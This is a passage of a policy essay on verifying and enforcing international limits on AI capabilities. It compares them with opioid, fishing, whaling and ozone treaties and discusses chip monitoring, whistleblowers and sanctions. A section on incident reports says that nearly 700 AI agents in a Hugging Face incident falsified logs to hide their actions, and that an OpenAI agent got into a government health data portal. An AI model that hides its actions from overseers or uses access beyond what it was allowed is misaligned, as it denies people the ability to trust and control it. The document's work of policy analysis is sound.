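For years the International Narcotics Control Board has reported few or no diversions of narcotic drugs from legal international trade. The board runs the system, so it has an interest in saying this, but the black market supports the claim, since traffickers deal mostly in heroin and illegally made fentanyl that were never part of the legal supply. The cap works on legal producers but does little to stop illegal ones.

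The international limit on opioids also does little about overuse within a country. In 2012, American pharmacies dispensed about 255 million opioid prescriptions, or roughly four for every five people, while addiction and overdoses spread. The United States did not need to evade the limit, because the limit was based on the country's own estimates of medical need. A government that sets its limit too high can comply with it and still fail to protect people.

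Elsewhere, patients get far too little pain relief. The Lancet Commission on Palliative Care and Pain Relief, led by Felicia Knaul, reported in 2017 that the world distributed opioids equivalent to 298.5 tonnes of morphine a year, of which low-income countries received 0.1 tonnes. More than 61 million people a year experienced serious suffering from illness that palliative care could have eased, over 80 per cent of them in low- and middle-income countries. The commission estimated that enough morphine to close the gap would cost about $145 million a year at the lowest prices available. That is a small sum in global health, so the price of the drug cannot be the main obstacle.

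A government can raise the ceiling on its morphine supply at any time by submitting a higher estimate, so the ceiling itself is usually not the cause of a shortage. But many governments base their estimates on past consumption. If hospitals had almost no morphine last year, the government orders almost none for this year, and the shortage is mistaken for a lack of demand. Fear of addiction and of prosecution makes shortages worse. India grows opium poppies legally and exports the opium, yet in 1985 it passed a harsh drug law under which doctors and pharmacies faced long prison sentences for mistakes and needed complicated licences for every purchase. Its medical use of morphine then fell by more than 90 per cent in little over a decade.

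Uganda belongs to the same convention and has done much better than most poor countries. Since 2004, it has let specially trained nurses prescribe morphine, which patients get free. The convention therefore allows good access, and its preamble calls these drugs "indispensable for the relief of pain and suffering". But governments set up inspections and penalties to stop the drugs from being diverted, and nothing comparable to make sure patients receive them.

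### Lessons for an AI limit

A state that reported a dangerous AI model could see its companies lose foreign customers, as Kenya lost travellers, so an agreement that relied on such reports should set out in advance what help the state would get and how far others could go in response. The antibiotic record suggests that governments would gladly write national AI safety plans and endorse worldwide targets, so a limit would have to specify which capability each government must keep its companies from releasing. The opioid system is the best precedent for controlling access, especially to chips, because exporters and importers can both count them and the main suppliers could refuse to sell more than a set amount to a non-party. It would work less well for a model's weights, because a thief can copy them without changing the supplier's stock. Letting each government declare its own need for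 a restricted capability would also be risky. A rich state could declare whatever its companies wanted to sell, while a hospital in a poor state went without permitted tools for defending its network. To prevent this, the agreement would need to include a duty to supply approved users as well as to refuse the rest.

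## How fishing, whaling and environmental treaties have been kept and broken

Fishing, whaling and environmental treaties have a mixed record. The treaty that protects the ozone layer has nearly ended the use of the gases that damage it most, but the Soviet Union broke the whaling convention for about 30 years and no other member formally accused it. Counting the whales that a fleet kills in the Antarctic, or finding a factory that secretly makes a banned gas, is much harder than counting the morphine in a locked warehouse.

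### Bluefin tuna

Atlantic bluefin are large, valuable tuna, and most of the catch goes to Japan. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets a yearly catch limit for the eastern stock, which spawns in the Mediterranean. ICCAT's members include the European Union, Japan, Turkey and Libya.

For years the limit was so high that fleets could obey it and still overfish the stock. In 1994, ICCAT told its members to cut eastern catches by a quarter by the end of 1998, according to a document from CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species. But in 2006 the limit was still 32,000 tonnes. Scientists thought fleets should take only about 15,000 tonnes, according to a statement by the conservation group WWF, reprinted in Pick-upau's *Environmental Panorama*.

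Many fleets exceeded the catch limits. WWF estimated that fishers took 44,948 tonnes in 2004, 40 per cent over the limit, and 45,547 tonnes in 2005, according to a news summary by Alana Herro. France reported catching 9,455 tonnes in 2005 against a quota of 6,192. ICCAT's scientists estimated from the size of the fleet that the 2007 catch was about 61,000 tonnes, roughly twice that year's limit of 29,500, although declared catches were much closer to the limit.

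The owners had bought more boats than the quota could support. WWF calculated that the vessels added between 1997 and 2007 needed to catch far more than the entire quota to cover their costs. Owners with loans to repay had a strong reason to under-report their catch, and governments with many such owners in their ports had a reason not to check those reports closely.

ICCAT responded slowly, adopting a 15-year recovery plan in November 2006 that lowered the catch limit in steps until 2010, according to a European Community regulation. Two months later, members met in Tokyo but failed to agree on how to divide the quota. Libya and Turkey set their own quotas, which would have brought the planned catch for 2007 to 32,414 tonnes, more than the year before (Pick-upau, *The future looks bleak for Mediterranean*, 2007).

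Two later measures probably did more. Because illegal fishing was undermining the plan, ICCAT adopted a system of catch documents in 2007. A document follows each consignment of fish from the boat to the buyer, and importing members turn away fish without one. Since Japan bought most of the catch, its customs officers could check much of the trade without going to sea. In 2009, Monaco proposed that CITES ban international trade in the species. ICCAT cut the limit from 22,000 tonnes to 13,500 for 2010, shortly before CITES members voted on the ban and rejected it. The timing suggests that fear of losing the Japanese market contributed to the cut, though the scientists' warnings had also become more urgent.

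Cheating continued for a while. Antonius Gagern and colleagues compared trade records with quotas and found that the catch exceeded the limit by 62 per cent over 2005–2011 and by 77 per cent over 2008–2011, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Illegal Bluefin* (2012). The total catch may still have fallen, because the quota was much smaller by then. A catch 77 per cent above 13,500 tonnes would be about 23,900 tonnes, roughly half of WWF's estimate for 2005.

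ICCAT's 2012 assessment found that the stock was growing, and the industry site Saving Seafood quoted Dr Santiago of ICCAT's scientific committee as saying that the spawning stock was "definitely increasing". Pew Charitable Trusts objected that the assessment had assumed no illegal fishing since 2008. That was a fair criticism of the method, but the stock does seem to have recovered. ICCAT raised the limit to 36,000 tonnes for 2020 and to more than 40,000 for 2023, and in 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the species from "endangered" to "least concern". Some good spawning years also helped. In the model fishery of ten fleets, one cheat could ruin a stock if the limit left no margin, but ICCAT eventually cut its limit far enough to leave one.

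### Soviet whaling

Fifteen nations signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946, which the International Whaling Commission (IWC) administers. The rules capped the total catch, protected some species, set minimum lengths for whales that could be caught and required each country to report its kills. The Soviet Union signed, but from 1948 its fleets secretly ignored most of these rules.

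Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, reconstructed the true catch from formerly secret industry reports and from interviews with whalers and biologists. They estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them, about a third, out of their reports. Some species fared far worse than that average:

| Soviet catch | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic humpback whales | 2,710 | 48,721 |
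| Southern right whales | 4 | 3,368 |
| North Pacific sperm whales | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| Antarctic fin whales | 52,931 | 44,960 |

Soviet officials reported more fin whales, which were legal to catch, than their fleets had killed, perhaps to account for the oil and meat from whales killed illegally.

The fleets also falsified the sex and length of the sperm whales they killed, reporting large numbers of undersized females as males. These reports led other IWC members to conclude that whalers were taking too many males, so they lowered the minimum length from 11.6 metres to 9.2 to shift the hunt towards smaller females, which were in fact the depleted group.

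The Soviet planning system gave whaling fleets their motive to break the rules. Ministries set production targets without regard to how many whales were left. Crews that met the targets earned bonuses of 25 to 60 per cent of their salary, and planners often made one year's catch the next year's target. In 1966, one fleet killed 73 per cent of its whales in violation of the rules and still missed its target.

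Other countries saw signs of the Soviet cheating. Whalers saw Soviet ships hunting out of season. Soviet fleets returned two tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, and claimed to have found them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. Three scientists who assessed the stocks in the early 1960s found the Soviet figures so odd that they ignored most of them. In 1960, Norwegian whaling companies and officials discussed the cheating among themselves but did not raise it at the IWC because they feared that the Soviet Union would leave. The convention also had no procedure for members to report one another's breaches.

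In 1954 Norway proposed putting international observers on whaling ships, but none sailed until 1972. Soviet delegates first said that a scheme would be worthless while some whaling nations were outside the convention. When those nations returned, the delegates wanted to settle national quotas first, and they insisted that observers on Soviet ships come from communist countries. Japan often helped them delay. A secret Soviet report of 1961 explains the reluctance. It said that 60 per cent of the whales Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were killed in violation of the rules.

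The observers did not end the cheating. Soviet ships carried Japanese observers and Japanese ships carried Soviet ones while the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan, and some Japanese observers knew of illegal catches and went along with them. Crews tricked other observers. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes how they distracted one for the half hour they needed to cut up a forbidden whale. Crews killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year.

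The full story of Soviet whaling came out only after the Cold War, when the Russian scientist Alexey Yablokov told 1,500 colleagues about it in what the introduction to Berzin's *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* calls "a national confession". Soviet biologists had kept secret records, which let researchers replace most of the false catch figures for the Southern Hemisphere, according to *Illegal Soviet Whaling* (2016). By then, whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand had long since closed for lack of humpbacks. A 2011 estimate put the number of right whales in the eastern North Pacific at about 30.

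### The Montreal Protocol

Refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam once contained chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. These gases drift up to the stratosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys ozone, the gas that shields people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs. They later agreed to phase them out completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poor ones.

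The protocol restricts trade with states that have not joined. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members. Later they were also barred from exporting CFCs to non-members and from importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it kept to the same limits. Because most of the large markets were inside the protocol, staying out meant losing customers and suppliers. Penalties moved the 20-state model towards full membership in the same way.

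Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. They dropped the idea in 1993 as impractical, because customs officers can't tell by looking at a circuit board whether it was cleaned that way.

Trade restrictions alone would have been hard on poor countries, for which CFCs were a cheap way to give people refrigerators. China and India did not sign at first. In 1990, members set up a Multilateral Fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals, and gave those countries an extra ten years to do so. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries have since paid more than $4 billion into the fund. Every state eventually joined, and *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes the protocol as the UN's first universally ratified treaty. Because the trade restrictions and the fund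 came within a few years of each other, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to countries' decisions to join.

### The missing CFC-11

The most serious known breach of the Montreal Protocol involved CFC-11, a gas used mainly in foam. Countries had reported production close to zero since 2006, but scientists measuring the air at remote stations noticed that the gas was not disappearing as it should.

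Sunlight in the stratosphere slowly destroys CFC-11, at about 1.7 per cent of the total a year if the gas lasts 57.5 years on average. With no emissions, the concentration would fall at that rate. Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by only 0.85 per cent a year, because leaks from old foam and equipment replaced about half of what sunlight destroyed. The decline should have sped up as the old foam emptied. Instead, by 2015–2017 it had slowed to about 0.4 per cent a year, which suggests that emissions were replacing about three-quarters of the loss.

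*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) estimated that annual emissions had risen by about a quarter after 2012, or 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Changes in air circulation may have exaggerated the rise by up to half, but they could not explain all of it. The gap in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also widened by 50 per cent, which happened in simulations only when emissions rose. Leaks from old products were an unlikely cause, since the leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years.

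After 2012, CFC-11 levels at an observatory in Hawaii began to rise and fall with those of other industrial pollutants from eastern Asia, which also gave a rough location for the source. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was making the gas without reporting it.

A year later, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced part of the global increase to eastern China. It combined readings from a South Korean and a Japanese station with weather models that show where polluted air has come from. Emissions from eastern China had risen by around 7,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2017, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounting for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase (Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*). Investigators from the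 Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already visited the area and found in 2018 that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11 widely and illegally (*New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*).

The Chinese government stepped up inspections and closed some illegal plants, though inspectors found only a small part of the production needed to explain the emissions. Between 2018 and 2019, global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes a year, to roughly their level before the breach. Eastern China accounted for perhaps 60 per cent of the fall, so producers elsewhere, whom nobody has identified, had probably stopped as well. The Conversation (2019) points out that the monitoring network has gaps, and a factory far from any station would be much harder to trace.

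If emissions stay low, the harm to the ozone layer should be limited, although the new foam will leak for decades. The episode is the best evidence for Chayes and Chayes's argument that exposure can work without punishment. But China's central government does not seem to have wanted the production, whereas Soviet ministries ordered the illegal whaling themselves, so publicity might have done less to stop it.

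### Kyoto, Canada and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions for the years 2008 to 2012. The limits averaged about 5 per cent below 1990 levels. Developing countries, including China, had no limits. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

The Kyoto Protocol's penalty was stiff on paper. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 per cent, and could not sell emission permits in the meantime. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it, so it was over its limit by about 23 per cent of its 1990 emissions. After five years at that rate, Canada would owe about a year and a half of its 1990 emissions, including the extra 30 per cent.

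Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol before it could be penalized for missing its emissions target. The protocol allowed withdrawal with a year's notice, which the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced in December 2011. He said that buying enough permits to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the end of the period covered by the target.

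A country could have escaped the debt without leaving the protocol, because the debt was due in a second period whose limits governments had yet to negotiate. The country could demand a loose limit or refuse one. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but accepted no limits for the second period.

All 36 countries that took part in the Kyoto Protocol's first period to the end complied, though nine of them emitted more than their limit and covered the difference with permits. This record is less impressive than it looks, because it is the kind of compliance Downs and colleagues warned about. Emissions in Russia and eastern Europe had collapsed along with industry there before anyone signed, so those countries met their limits easily and had permits to spare.

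The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoids the problem by imposing weaker duties. Each state chooses its own target and must submit a new one every five years, but has no legal duty to meet it. The committee that oversees compliance cannot punish states. Almost every state joined, including China and India, whose emissions Kyoto had not limited. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that if every state met its target, the world would still warm by 2.3 to 2.5 degrees Celsius this century, more than the agreement's goal of well below 2 degrees. Even with these weak duties, the United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

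### Why Montreal did better

| | Main actors | Detection from outside | Substitutes | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluefin | Several fishing states with hundreds of large boats | Poor at sea, better in trade records | Other fish for diners, little for boat owners | Possible loss of the Japanese market |
| Whaling | Five main whaling nations | Poor, because ships hunted far from land | Other oils and meat, which Soviet planners ignored | Very low |
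| Montreal | A few chemical companies at first, later almost every state | Good, but slow | Good and soon affordable | Lost trade and, for poor states, lost funding |
| Kyoto | 37 industrialised countries and everyone in them who burns fuel | Fairly good, from fuel statistics | Expensive at the time | A year's notice |

Whaling limits failed to protect the whales even though only five nations did most of the hunting on the open sea. One of the five cheated on an enormous scale. Any member could also exempt itself from a new decision by objecting within 90 days, and the countries that wanted stricter rules had almost nothing to threaten it with. Under the Kyoto Protocol, everyone could see that Canada was missing its target, but this information did not save the agreement.

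The Montreal Protocol had several advantages. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists scientific consensus, alternative technologies, and finance that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. The alternatives also changed the politics, because the large companies that made CFCs could expect to sell the replacements. DuPont, the biggest producer, publicly backed an international limit in 1986. The treaty's trade restrictions also made it costly for countries to stay out.

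The United States also expected to gain so much from fewer skin cancers that phasing out CFCs would have been worthwhile even if it acted alone. In the 20-state model, a state in that position has no reason to free ride. Finally, members can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, without a new treaty for every state to ratify. They used such votes to turn a promise to halve CFC use into a ban within a few years.

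### Whether an AI capability is like a CFC

The comparison is reasonably good on the supply side. A few companies make the strongest models, much as a few made CFCs. Members of an AI agreement could deny advanced chips to non-members, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests trade restrictions for those who break limits on compute.

Fable 5 was also a partial substitute for the restricted Mythos 5, since most of Anthropic's customers could do their ordinary work with it. A company with better safeguards might welcome a rule that forced its rivals to match them, as DuPont could welcome a ban on a product it knew how to replace. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* says that even its much stricter plan would leave most current AI development alone.

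Safer substitutes would not satisfy the AI users who matter most, though. A refrigerator works just as well with a different coolant, but an army that wants to attack computer networks can't use a model that refuses to do so. CFCs gave no country power over another, whereas an AI capability may be valuable because a rival lacks it. A fund that pays for substitutes could therefore persuade a hospital or a small state to accept limits, but it is unlikely to persuade a superpower. The scientific case for limiting AI is also weaker. Scientists had measured the hole in the ozone layer by 1985, whereas governments still disagree about how dangerous frontier models are, even after the cyber tests of 2026.

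The greatest difference between these treaties and limits on AI is in how violations can be detected. CFC-11 emissions were detected in Hawaii because the gas mixes into the atmosphere. A restricted model in a closed data centre releases nothing comparable. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) predicts that AI agreements will need on-site inspections and access to code and data centres, which a state has to permit. Customs officers also couldn't tell from a finished program which model wrote it, just as they couldn't tell from a clean circuit board whether it had been cleaned with CFCs.

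A system that detected breaches of AI limits as well as atmospheric monitoring detected the CFC-11 breach would still be too slow. About five years passed between the start of the extra CFC-11 emissions and the first published evidence. The ozone layer could withstand that delay because each year's emissions added only a little to a large stock and the breach could be stopped. An open-weight developer could match a restricted AI model within months, and nobody could undo the release of its weights.

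An AI limit would therefore cover a small number of producers, as the Montreal Protocol did, and could probably add similar trade measures, at least against smaller states. But it could not offer the United States or China a good substitute for what it restricted, or shut them out of a large enough market. That would make it uncomfortably similar to the whaling convention of the 1950s, in which a few powerful states reported on themselves and could leave with few consequences. Norway kept quiet about Soviet whaling to keep the Soviet Union in the convention, and the members of an AI agreement might keep quiet about American or Chinese violations for the same reason.

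## Detecting and answering a breach of an AI limit

Soviet fleets could hide their illegal whaling partly because no international observer sailed with them until 1972. To catch a similar breach of an AI limit, other states would need inspectors, instruments or informants inside data centres. They would also need a way to respond, which is hardest when the offending state is the United States or China.

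### What a verifier has to find out

Suppose an agreement lets a company run a model with dangerous hacking skills only for approved defenders, on at most 1,000 chips, and with its safeguards switched on. Someone checking this would have to answer five questions:

- Which model is running? Two models look the same from outside the building, and a little extra training can turn a permitted model into a forbidden one.
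- Where is it running? The company may keep copies in several countries, some of them on rented servers.
- At what scale? The answer depends on both the number of chips and the hours they work.
- For whom? The person at the keyboard may not be the person who holds the account.
- With which safeguards? A filter that worked during an inspection in March may be off in April.

Baker and colleagues would begin with declarations. Every organisation with a large cluster of AI chips would report, in confidence, that it had the cluster and what it ran there. A verifier would then check four claims:

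1. The chips did the work that the organisation declared.
2. That work complied with the rules.
3. The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no undeclared clusters.

A government that wanted to cheat would lie about whichever claim was easiest to fake. If the verifier had a 90 per cent chance of catching a lie about the declared clusters but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster, its chance of catching a careful cheat would be about 30 per cent.

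Baker and colleagues' scheme covers rules on models, data and code, so it helps least with identifying who is using the model. In June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to check its own customers' nationality, and a foreign inspector would know even less about them.

### Why a training run is easier to check

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for months, and the chips have to exchange data constantly, but a finished model may run on a single server. Scher and colleagues write that it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. They are unsure how hard it would be to check existing models, and expect it to get harder as models improve.

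One promising check on training, suggested in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), is to give a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. This would work well for a cap on training, because the group could not usefully join a large training run. But the group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little bandwidth, so the check would do nothing to enforce a deployment limit, which restricts answering those questions.

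Measurement error can also hide small deployments. If instruments measure the work of a 10,000-chip data centre to within 1 per cent, they could miss 100 chips, or 12 eight-chip servers. That is far too few to train a frontier model but enough to run a dozen copies of a model that fits on one server. Baker and colleagues designed six methods for large-scale deployments and think only two might work for smaller ones.

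To check safeguards, an inspector has to know what people asked the model and how it answered, and those exchanges may be private or secret. A secure computer could rerun a random sample of requests and report only whether the declared model gave the recorded answers. But the same model can answer the same question differently, because developers build in randomness and chips may round numbers differently. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to repeating an answer exactly and think fairly simple methods could remove all of them.

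Public sales of a forbidden model are easy to detect, since thousands of customers would witness them. It is harder to detect a model that a company or government uses privately.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, three that rely on technology and three that rely on people. Each could in principle verify compliance without the others.

The most direct method uses security features inside the AI chips. One feature lets a chip start only with approved system software. Another lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can copy. With both, a chip could sign a record of which model produced which answer, and a foreign verifier could test the model without seeing its weights. Versions of these features already exist, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used some in a pilot with Anthropic. The features are not yet secure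 enough to stop a determined government. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such products from Intel and AMD. China would also have to trust American-designed chips. A hardware flaw usually can't be repaired, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps avoid some of these problems because they are separate devices that both sides can examine before installation. They record a random sample of the data passing between chips, which analysts compare with the declared work. The strongest version requires manufacturers to redesign the parts next to the chips. Taps are also useful only if the data is unencrypted or the owner shares the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between the data centre and the outside world instead. This may suit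 a deployment limit because outside users' requests and the model's answers pass through that link, but it would reveal less about a model whose users are all inside the building.

Other devices measure power, heat or electromagnetic signals. A verifier uses these measurements to estimate how much work the chips did and checks whether the declared jobs account for it. The verifier also reruns random pieces of those jobs on a separate cluster that both sides have secured. The sensors could be simple and fit existing data centres, but precise measurements might require one for every chip, which means making and installing millions. Even then, the estimates would be too rough to find a few servers.

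Whistleblower programmes need much less preparation. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send staff to private meetings with the verifier, all of the same length, so that nobody can tell who reported something. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. If 300 people know about a breach and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 95 per cent. If only ten people know, it is about 10 per cent. Whistleblowers are therefore probably more useful against secret training than against a small secret deployment, which a handful of people could run. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but loyal colleagues may not.

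A verifier could also interview staff and look for contradictions, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do. Interviews would be easy to start, but their value depends on how well people lie. More reliable lie detectors would help, though Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them, since the technology could be abused.

The last layer is national intelligence. Spies can intercept messages, recruit informants and break into computers without the target government's permission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of violations from national agencies. But a government may be unable to show others its evidence without revealing how it got it. Smaller members of an agreement would have to rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

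### How the layers work together

A government that tried to fool the monitoring instruments would need engineers to do it, and any of them might report it. Technical monitoring and whistleblowing therefore make each other more effective. This protection may weaken as AI takes over engineers' work and fewer people know what a data centre is doing.

Several layers also help to separate real breaches from false alarms. Suppose a verifier makes 1,000 checks, and two of them are at sites where a breach is taking place. Each layer detects 90 per cent of breaches but also raises an alarm at 5 per cent of innocent sites. The results depend on how many layers have to agree before the verifier acts:

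| Layers that must agree | Real breaches flagged, on average | False alarms, on average | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 50 | 3% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 39% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 92% |

With one layer, the verifier would accuse about 28 innocent sites for every guilty one, and governments would soon stop taking the accusations seriously. With three layers, nearly every accusation would be correct, and the verifier would still find almost three-quarters of the breaches. These figures are invented and assume that the layers make their mistakes independently.

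The technical layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around them until there is substantial progress. Research on them has received very little money. One leading approach, tamper-resistant devices attached to chips, received $4.1 million in grants in 2024.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an early start, because inspectors with physical access can often do what the technology can't yet. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras now. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards rather than hunt for secret data centres, since many small sites could work together as one. They also think engineers could design and test one type of attached device in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Their most useful suggestion for deployment is to keep a model's weights inside one heavily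 secured data centre and monitor it closely, because a verifier would otherwise have to find every copy of the model.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also judges that states could start physical inspections now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Governments could practise by checking compliance with export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video tours in which an auditor directs the camera around a foreign data centre to confirm that restricted chips are there. Such a tour would not show which model the chips were running, but it would give both sides experience of being inspected.

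### Incident reports as evidence

Some breaches would come to light through accidents. Nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face incident and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. Neither case broke an international limit, because none existed, but both show how a victim may discover a problem the developer has missed. The falsified logs are also a reason for verifiers not to rely on records that a model can edit.

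Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the United States and China could notify each other of serious AI incidents, each would need to make its large AI companies report them. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notification and assign technical staff to the work. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that neither American federal law nor the White House accord specifically requires companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The Chinese government has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several ministries and agencies. The planned channel between the two countries was still not operating in mid-November 2026, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

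Even a good reporting system would miss many breaches, because a forbidden model that quietly spies on foreign networks may cause nothing that anyone reports. A reported accident doesn't prove a breach either, since a permitted model can cause one. Reports are more useful for deciding who is to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government should spot a violation on its territory sooner than an international verifier would, so if it doesn't report one, it may have been involved. This gives governments a reason to report, as long as others don't punish them for it, as Saudi Arabia in effect punished Kenya.

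### The comparison with nuclear inspection

The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites around the world. Its inspectors compare a country's nuclear material with what the government has declared and test samples from the surroundings for traces that secret work can leave.

AI chips are in some ways easier to track than uranium. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the AI processors. But inspectors can't tell from a chip what it has been used for. They can detect a theft of uranium because some is missing from their count, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place. Running a forbidden model also leaves none of the radioactive dust that inspectors can collect at nuclear sites.

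The IAEA is a poor precedent for inspecting the United States and China, because both are recognised nuclear powers and open only the civilian sites they choose to its inspectors. The treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's former missile factories. The inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving the factory but could not go inside it. Those checks were enough to look for missiles and would probably be enough to look for chips, but they would miss software sent over a network.

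### Who could punish the United States or China

Once verification reveals a breach, the other members still need a response that hurts the violator more than it hurts them. Most of the usual responses work badly against the two strongest AI powers.

| Response | Who could use it against the United States | Who could use it against China |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone with evidence they can show | Anyone with evidence they can show |
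| Loss of shared benefits | Few, since it would supply most of them | The United States, if it had shared anything China needed |
| Refusal of chips or models | Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, at great risk to themselves | The United States and its partners, which already refuse a lot |
| Trade measures | China and the European Union | The United States and the European Union |
| Sanctions | China and willing partners, but not the UN Security Council | The United States and willing partners, but not the Security Council |
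| Force | Nobody, without risking nuclear war | Nobody, without risking nuclear war |

The Security Council can't act because both countries have a veto. Publicity helped end the secret production of CFC-11, but it would probably do less against a government that had secretly deployed a forbidden model itself.

Threatening to stop chip sales to China is a weaker response to a breach when those sales are already banned. According to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026), the American chip rule of November 2026 even targets Chinese companies' use of data centres in third countries. That month the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, also promised to protect sensitive AI technology together. The United States might have more influence if it sold China some of these chips under inspection and could stop deliveries after a breach.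 Baker and colleagues note that good checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some blanket bans and earn American companies more money.

Technology could also make the punishment automatic. Scher and colleagues would allow devices that let the agreement's governing body, the Executive Council, switch off chips when it can't confirm compliance. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to give a rival any control over such a switch. Requiring both governments to approve each use would reassure them, but a violator could then block its own punishment. Baker and colleagues describe a milder design that would show the verifier which chips were operating without giving it the power to stop them.

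The easiest threat for either country to carry out is to stop complying itself. If China deployed a forbidden model, an American company could release its own restricted model within days. The threat might deter a government that values the limit, but it would do little to deter one that had already decided to leave, and carrying it out would end the protection for everyone else.

### Measures against states that stay outside

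Scher and colleagues describe more options against weaker states. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, members would ban imports of AI services from states outside it and refuse to supply those states with advanced chips or the machines to make them. Researchers who moved abroad to do forbidden work would risk arrest. Members would also offer rewards, such as technical help and supervised access to their computing clusters, and richer states would pay part of the monitoring costs.

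Under the agreement's terms, a state could not avoid a penalty by withdrawing, the way Canada avoided Kyoto's. It would have to give 12 months' notice, then hand over its large chip clusters for removal or make them permanently unusable. But someone would still have to make the United States or China give up the chips.

If an outsider or a member still moved towards superintelligence, the draft would authorise "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres. They are a last resort, and a state would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review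 the action.

Such attacks could start the kind of war that an agreement should help to prevent. The draft calls them escalatory. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, so a non-member whose data centre was bombed would have made no such promise. Its allies might also respond, and a government that expected an attack could hide its work or build faster.

Scher and colleagues reply that states already attack programmes that frighten them, regardless of treaties, and that writing the threat down would make it a better deterrent and let members limit its use. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that a clear warning helps prevent war through miscalculation. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends a related plan, in which states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage. It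 argues that the danger comes from the attempt to build superintelligence, which would create great tension between states with or without such a plan.

A clear warning is probably safer than a vague one, but the historical examples in the draft don't prove this. They include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which has them, has faced severe sanctions instead. The case for force also depends on believing that superintelligence could kill everyone. Few governments would consider a model that breaks into bank networks dangerous enough to justify a war.

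### A suspicious data centre

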